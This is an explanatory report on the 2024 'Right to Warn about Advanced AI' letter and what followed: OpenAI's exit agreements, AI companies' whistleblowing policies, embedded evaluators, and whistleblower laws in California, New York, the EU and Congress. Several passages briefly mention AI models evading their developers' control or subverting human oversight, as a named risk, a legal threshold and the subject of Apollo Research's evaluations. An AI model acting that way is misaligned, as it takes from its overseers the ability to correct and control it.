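# The influence and legacy of the "Right to Warn about Advanced AI" letter

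## What did the letter ask for, and what had already changed before it appeared?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. It called on companies building the most advanced AI systems to accept four principles that would let staff warn boards, regulators and the public about risks without punishment. Eighteen days earlier, the news site Vox had exposed the contracts OpenAI used to keep former employees from criticising it, and OpenAI had withdrawn most of those terms before the letter came out. Any account of the letter's influence therefore has to separate its effects from those of the Vox report.

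Seven people signed the letter by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had worked at OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which is consistent with the fear of retaliation that the signatories described but doesn't show how justified it was. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo and Ziegler were co-organisers, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

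### The argument

The signatories named risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could end in human extinction. They wrote that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, no duty to share it with anyone else, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories argued that current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

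The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise their concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to reveal a company's non-public information.

The law offered limited help. Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of earned benefits, for certain reports, but those reports usually have to concern illegal acts, and many AI risks break no law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round and misrepresents the test results in public. Whether it has broken the law is highly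 uncertain, so an employee who quietly told a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired them. California's whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold consider the most important existing protection for staff at these companies, covers only reports of lawbreaking. US federal employees, by contrast, are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

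Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower attorney, however, argued that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that should cover a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic outcome, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). If Kohn is right, the signatories somewhat overstated the gap in legal protection. But an employee usually has to argue for such an exception in court after being fired, so it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to speak. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about NDAs. A company might well lose a suit against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of the suit could still keep people quiet.

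### The four principles

How the principles apply depends on what kind of information a person wants to share, but the letter does not define its terms. Saunders, one of its signatories, does so in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, describing a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. Saunders defines confidential information as anything non-public about the company. Trade secrets are a much smaller part of that, limited to knowledge of how the internal systems work that would let another organisation copy them and take away the company's competitive advantage.

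| Principle | What the company would commit to | Information covered, according to Saunders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No gagging of criticism | Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits | Public facts and personal opinions |
| 2. Anonymous reporting | To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
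| 3. Open criticism | To let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected | Confidential information related to a concern, without trade secrets or other intellectual property |
| 4. No retaliation for going public | Not to retaliate against current or former staff who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern |

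Saunders illustrates the distinction with a hypothetical company whose managers say openly to staff that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but would still breach a typical confidentiality agreement. The third principle would free that employee to speak, without allowing anyone to publish the design of a model.

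Saunders wants anonymous reports to reach people outside the company at the same time as the board, so that someone without a conflict of interest can judge them. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing.

The fourth principle goes furthest because it could cover trade secrets, but it is conditional. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once there is an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, staff should stay free to take their concerns to the public. This gives a company a reason to create such a process, since it would then hear about problems before the press does.

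The signatories left open what counts as "adequate" and who decides that a process has "failed". In Saunders's example, a company promises a reply within 30 days, and an employee who hears nothing in that time could then talk to a reporter, disclosing as little as possible. An employee who skipped the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property would get no protection. A harder case is an employee who gets a prompt answer but thinks it is wrong, because the company and the employee would each have an interest in defining failure their own way. Even Bullock and Arnold, who favour legal protection for AI whistleblowers, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. Saunders conceded that the proposals were "principles, not laws" and that any company adopting them would have to work out the details.

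### The exit agreements and OpenAI's reversal

The scandal that preceded the letter concerned a different contract term, the non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise a company even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements with such clauses since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post Adam Scholl co-wrote on the discussion site LessWrong. The pressure to sign came from vested equity, the shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. At a start-up, these can be worth far more than the employee's salary.

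Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said so in a LessWrong comment on 11 May, adding that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company later. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still bound him.

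On 17 May, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper named Kokotajlo as someone who had left without signing. According to her later account, relayed by AIWI, OpenAI contacted him within three hours of publication.

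Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, writing that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May a second Vox report cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 that gave OpenAI near-arbitrary power to take back former employees' equity or block them from selling it. OpenAI had also given at least two departing employees only seven days to sign. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, the company told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the company-run sales in which staff can sell their units for cash. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked at its rival Anthropic, alleged that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

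On 23 May, OpenAI gave way and promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. This covered Kokotajlo too. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority were released; the Associated Press later wrote that everyone was. A week after OpenAI's message, Scholl's post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, while only five had publicly reported a release. The low count is weak evidence that others remained bound. One former employee commented on the post that he had hesitated to mention his release because he was still not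 supposed to admit that the clause had existed.

The reversal addressed much of the first principle, but only at OpenAI and only as a promise. Bullock and Arnold point out that no law stopped OpenAI or a competitor from proposing similar terms again. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not made clear whether it might bar critics from ever selling their equity. The confidentiality agreements, the signatories' main grievance, remained in force.

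### How OpenAI and outside critics responded

OpenAI replied to the letter on the day it appeared. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that OpenAI also mentioned regular question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. Google DeepMind had no immediate comment.

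OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles in its statement. None of the measures it listed was new. AIWI dates the hotline to April 2024 and the committee to late May. OpenAI also did not say that any of these channels led to a regulator or an independent organisation. The second principle included those recipients so that employees would not have to trust the company.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who directs its Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, had a quite different complaint. In *The Open Letter*, he wrote that he had expected details about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and found it "baffling" that the text was about regulations and NDAs instead. He argued that if the signatories believed the dangers were real, they should speak up now and accept the consequences, since they were clever people who would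 always find work.

He was right about the contents. The letter lists dangers in one sentence and discloses no new facts about them. The press coverage added little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in that day's New York Times. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's model, without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

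The signatories had already answered in the letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Platformer accepted this as one possible explanation, and it is reasonable for people who had left OpenAI knowing its secrets. Outsiders cannot check it, because they cannot tell someone with nothing to reveal from someone bound by an agreement. The explanation probably does not fit every signatory. Ziegler told the Associated Press that he had not feared speaking out internally when he worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021, and that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to be more open. Hammond's charge that nobody had made a sacrifice first is unfair to Kokotajlo, who had put most of his family's wealth at risk before the letter was written.

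### Telling the letter's effects from those of the scandal

A change is more likely to have resulted from the letter if it came after 4 June 2024, if it was not already under way by then, and if the people who made it cited the letter.

The letter can't have caused OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements, which came twelve days earlier. The company probably wasn't trying to head off a letter it knew was coming, either. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, approached Kokotajlo only after Vox's report, according to AIWI, and The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* described the group on 4 June as having rallied "in recent days". By OpenAI's own account, the change began even earlier, since Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in May that the team had caught the equity provision about a month before.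 Even so, the company was still pressing departing employees to sign that spring, and it made its public promises only after Vox published.

The letter deserves no credit for the reversal, but Kokotajlo, who helped to organise it, deserves some because his earlier refusal had helped bring the contracts to light.

Dates are less useful for judging what caused changes after 4 June, because the scandal was still having effects of its own. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about the company's NDAs, which Vox had already made notorious. Better evidence of the letter's influence is that a lawmaker or company named it, or adopted something found in its four principles but not in the May promises, such as a reporting channel outside the company. A company's failure to mention the letter is weaker evidence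 against its influence than a lawmaker's, since few companies like to admit that critics influenced them.

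## How far do AI companies now meet the four principles?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted parts of the first three principles, but neither has accepted the fourth. Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had published too little by January 2026 for outsiders to judge them.

Most of the measures the two companies have adopted are voluntary promises. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that an internal policy gives staff no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them. US technology companies also usually employ people "at will", which gives managers wide discretion to dismiss them.

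### Exit agreements

OpenAI's compliance with the first principle still depends on the message it sent former staff in May 2024. Its current whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), contains no commitment on non-disparagement clauses or vested equity. The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who works for OpenAI and raises a concern in good faith, but only an appendix for the European Union extends this protection to former employees, who were bound by the old exit agreements. OpenAI could bring those agreements back without breaching this policy, though it would break a public promise and probably cause another scandal.

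Anthropic has put more in writing. In July 2024 it announced that it had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. It started nine days after OpenAI's retreat and three days before the letter, so the OpenAI scandal is more likely to have prompted the removal. The letter could have encouraged Anthropic to make the change public, but the dates alone can't show that.

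The commitment is now in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It may still use non-disparagement clauses for other purposes, but they can't cover safety concerns or forbid anyone to reveal that they exist. The commitment does not mention vested equity, which the first principle also covers. "Safety concerns" may also be narrower than the letter's "risk-related concerns", which could include the effect of AI on inequality.

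The standard exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not public.

### What happens to a report at OpenAI

In October 2024, four months after the letter, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its reporting policy. In that first version, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct, meaning breaches of the law or of company policy. If an employee thought a lawful product launch was dangerous, OpenAI treated this only as a concern about a "business or policy" decision and referred it to the teams responsible for the subject. The people who made a decision could therefore end up judging the complaint about it.

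The revision of 12 January 2026 added a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns". It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. That is close to the letter's idea of a risk-related concern.

Suppose an OpenAI employee thinks, like the staff in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, that the safeguards on a dangerous new model are easy to get round. The report would travel as follows:

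1. OpenAI encourages the employee to raise the problem in ordinary discussions with colleagues first. At any time, though, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance manages.
2. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They may conclude that the right people have made the decision, or are making it, and take the matter no further.
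3. Otherwise Compliance may pass the concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate".
4. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over. AIWI found no right of appeal and no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. For reports of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI praised the deadlines as a general improvement, but the policy sets none for safety concerns. Our employee would do better to allege that the company had broken a rule, for instance by misrepresenting its test results. The signatories had wanted the distinction between safety concerns and rule-breaking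 to matter less.

The letter also asked for anonymity that staff could verify. OpenAI tells staff that it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter, but the policy gives them no way to check this. The 2024 version forbade personnel to try to identify anonymous reporters, but the new version omits this rule. Technical protections also help little if only two or three people could have known the facts in the report.

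AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 policy. AIWI judged that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 most critical, and called the revised policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy any frontier AI company had published. But it still could not tell how independent Compliance was from OpenAI's lawyers and executives. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's findings, and a California law on reporting channels took effect the same month.

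That makes it hard to credit the letter with the revision. The new policy lacks a channel to an independent organisation, which would have been better evidence of the letter's influence because neither OpenAI's May 2024 promises nor its existing hotline included one.

### What happens to a report at Anthropic

Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. It sent a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, so sources give both dates. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP.

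AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, and by default the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. The officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, so the person receiving a complaint may have approved the decision it concerns.

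Anthropic's RSP partly addresses this conflict. Staff must also be able to take a concern to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and document its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether substantiated or not, and hears promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI's policy does not guarantee its board comparable information about safety concerns.

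The channel's main weakness is its scope, because poor safeguards on our hypothetical model would not be a reportable breach if they met the RSP's requirements. The scope also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP, as it did comprehensively in February 2026. For other concerns, Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

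AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The claim about regulators is doubtful, since that same month Anthropic published a framework for complying with the new California law.

### The campaign for published policies

AIWI had been pressing for publication since July 2025, when it launched its Publish Your Policies campaign. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The campaign asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full, then evidence of how well their systems work, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and whistleblowers' satisfaction with the outcome.

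The letter's influence on the campaign is documented. AIWI's open call, *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, quotes the signatories' argument that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and their demand for a verifiably anonymous process. The campaign's effect on companies is less clear. Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign's launch, but it also had the California law to consider.

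In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies and had disclosed little more than that the policies existed. AIWI thinks these companies' systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. This is plausible, because a company with a good policy has reason to publish it, but outsiders cannot check. According to AIWI, Google as a whole ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, which is indirect evidence for this view.

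The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, had the same problem. According to AIWI, the institute found in 2025 that unpublished policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the French company Mistral made a neutral assessment extremely difficult. A poor rating for whistleblowing may therefore partly reflect secrecy, and a company may get a better one just by disclosing more, without treating its staff any differently.

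### Could embedded evaluators be the independent recipient?

In autumn 2026 both companies began admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company and assess its models and safety practices. The letter asked for "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" to receive concerns, and some of these evaluators would fit that description.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can "speak directly to employees" and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that in October the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require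 narrow redactions.

An employee could presumably raise a concern when evaluators question them, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's employees have a protected right to approach the evaluators, let alone anonymously. They might also hesitate to confide in Accenture, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced pilots on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether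 models try to subvert human control, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week project. An employee whose concern arose after the pilots ended, or fell outside their subjects, would have to take it to someone else.

The evaluators can talk to OpenAI's researchers and engineers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it may publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's tip could therefore give Apollo something to investigate, and disclosing a refusal would alert the public. But OpenAI could keep the substance of the tip private unless Apollo found other evidence.

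### Telling the government and telling the public

The third principle would let staff raise any concern with the public as well as with regulators, as long as they reveal no trade secrets, but OpenAI treats the two differently. Under its policy, staff are "always free" to report to an outside authority, including Congress, and need not warn the company first. OpenAI also refers them to the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues.

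In a statement published with the 2026 policy, OpenAI distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to share. That distinction alone would fit the third principle, but the policy goes further and lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks", as an example of misconduct. OpenAI expects staff to report colleagues for misconduct.

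Saunders's hypothetical employee, who tells outsiders about managers' indifference to fairness, could therefore commit misconduct at OpenAI without revealing a trade secret. The company enforces its information rules. In October 2026 it defended dismissing three safety researchers by saying they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

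Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement protects criticism but does not release anyone from confidentiality. The company does make internal criticism better informed by sharing unredacted versions of its regular risk reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted versions with all staff who hold regular clearance. Anthropic says employees who see the full reports can object if the public version leaves out too much. They could apparently say in public that a report was misleading, but the RSP gives them no right to reveal what the company had cut.

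Staff may still not feel free to use these rights. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. AIWI gives no sample size, so its findings show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

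### The dispute over the fourth principle

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised in its published policies not to retaliate against an employee who discloses confidential information to the public after other channels fail. OpenAI comes closest in its appendix for the EU, where the law requires such protection. Under the appendix, public disclosure may be protected if the employee has already reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also be protected if the employee reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. These conditions resemble the letter's, but they apply to potential breaches of EU law, while the letter's principle would also protect warnings about risks that break no law.

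One objection is that such a right could expose secrets. OpenAI defends its ban on revealing them by citing the technology's implications for US national security. Another is that the right could weaken trust within companies. If any colleague might publish what they heard, managers may stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, and the people best placed to notice a danger would learn less about it.

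The signatories answer that staff would go public only as a last resort, and Saunders thinks they should then disclose as little as possible. This addresses the concern about secrets better than the concern about trust, because a manager choosing whom to invite can't know how careful each person will be. But OpenAI already accepts some of that risk, since any employee may go to a regulator or Congress without notice. Publication adds the danger that competitors and hostile governments will also read the disclosure, which is a good reason to keep the conditions strict.

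The signatories did not say when a process has "failed", and that question would soon arise at OpenAI. Compliance staff can close a case because the right people made the decision, even if the employee who raised it still thinks the model is dangerous. An independent recipient for concerns, which the second principle calls for, could decide whether the process had failed. The lack of one makes the fourth principle harder to adopt.

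The table rates the companies' published commitments, not how they behave. The ratings for reporting policies at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are as of January 2026.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No gagging of criticism | Partly met: relies on the May 2024 promises | Partly met: written commitment, but nothing on equity | Not disclosed |
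| 2. Anonymous reporting | Partly met: broad scope, no independent recipient | Partly met: regular reports to the board, but covers only RSP breaches | Not disclosed |
| 3. Open criticism | Partly met: free to tell authorities, not the press | Partly met: protects criticism, not disclosure | Not disclosed |
| 4. No retaliation for going public | Unmet, apart from limited protection under EU law | Unmet | Not disclosed |

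## What legal protection does an AI employee who warns have now?

In July 2024, about a month after the letter, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's NDAs broke federal whistleblower law by stopping staff from warning regulators. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the agency, including through this kind of contract. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule applies whether or not a particular employee kept quiet.

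Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns, and to explain how it was meeting its safety commitments. In August Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, asked Altman about possible SEC investigations, changes to the NDAs and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. According to AIWI, nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency normally announces penalties, so its silence suggests that it imposed none, though it could have made inquiries and dropped them.

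The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a securities law, may protect staff at listed companies such as Google and Meta, but only if they report shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out. An engineer who warns only that a model is dangerous needs a different law. As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union each offer some protection, but Congress has passed no such law specific to AI.

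### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it adds a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

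Its whistleblower chapter does not cover most of their staff. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Members of a safety team should qualify, but a software engineer who comes across the team's test results might not. The definition does not mention contractors.

A covered employee can report a violation of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or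 nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

Many serious concerns fall short of that. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, a small fraction of the threshold, so the employee would have to argue that crippled infrastructure could injure dozens of people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would probably not meet the catastrophic threshold,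 whatever OpenAI's motive.

Reporting a violation may prove more useful than warning of a disaster. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks state law. An employee who sees the company break a safety promise can therefore report a violation without predicting a disaster. This also helps employees outside the safety team, because California's older whistleblower statute protects employees in any role who report lawbreaking.

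SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or to independent bodies such as METR.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who reported a monthly update, and show the reports and responses at least once a quarter to officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. For concerns serious enough to qualify, the law sets a deadline and guarantees a route to the board, both of which OpenAI's own policy lacks.

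An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court may award legal fees to an employee who wins. It can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend the court's order. The Act's fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as false statements and breaches of a framework, but not retaliation.

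Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September (California Legislature, 2025), a little over three weeks before Newsom signed it. An Assembly committee analysis noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on recent amendments.

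AIWI counts the new law's reasonable-belief standard, shifted burden of proof and court orders among its strengths, and nobody lost the rights they had under the older statute. Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball had reacted favourably to the modest bill, though both were wary of burdening innovation. "Illusion" is too harsh a word for what safety staff gained, but it is closer to the truth for a colleague in another department who sees a danger that breaks no law.

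Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often employees use these rights, because the Attorney General's annual, anonymised reports on their disclosures do not begin until 2027.

### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has a lower threshold for protection. It protects workers in any industry who report something they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception among the states. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they normally have to try to notify their employer before reporting outside the company. The law is less useful to the many OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work in California.

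New York's RAISE Act covers frontier AI specifically. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days California generally allows, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It helps whistleblowers mainly indirectly, by creating new company duties whose violation an employee could report under the general whistleblower law.

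The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU's AI Office has also opened a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first to specialise in AI. Unlike the American statutes, European law can protect someone who takes a breach of EU law to the press, on the conditions that OpenAI sets out in its EU appendix.

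### The federal bill

According to the letter, whistleblower law overlooks dangers that are still legal. Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would address that gap. He introduced it on 15 May with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

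The bill sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount, and courts applying the same standard to federal employees have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak, as Sayidali and colleagues note. A whistleblower could go to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

No contract could waive these rights. A company could not enforce an NDA against someone for making a protected report, or require private arbitration before the person sought a remedy. Whistleblowers would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue the employer before a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Congress has passed similar laws for other industries since at least 1978, when it protected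 nuclear workers, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Because the bill does not define an appropriate response, the company could cite almost any safeguard in its defence. This looks like the most serious drafting problem, since AI companies usually do something about a risk, and the usual dispute is over whether they have done enough.

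Gitau and colleagues also identify gaps in who and what the bill covers. It might not protect evaluators from METR or Apollo Research against retaliation by an AI company they work inside, because they are not its employees or contractors. Double back pay might not include unvested shares, although self-reported figures suggest that equity makes up 44 to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. Workers on visas could lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. A company could still frighten staff into silence with an unenforceable NDA. Gitau and colleagues want a ban on such deterrents, modelled on the SEC's rule.

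The bill does not protect anyone who goes to the press. Bullock and Arnold worry about leaked trade secrets and think it is sensible to protect only disclosures made to the government or within the company. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger were imminent and serious, but never for classified information. They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. No American bill discussed here has adopted their proposal, which is close to the letter's fourth principle.

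### Congress and the threat of pre-emption

BillTrack50 lists no action on S. 1792 since its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the amendment had not become law. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

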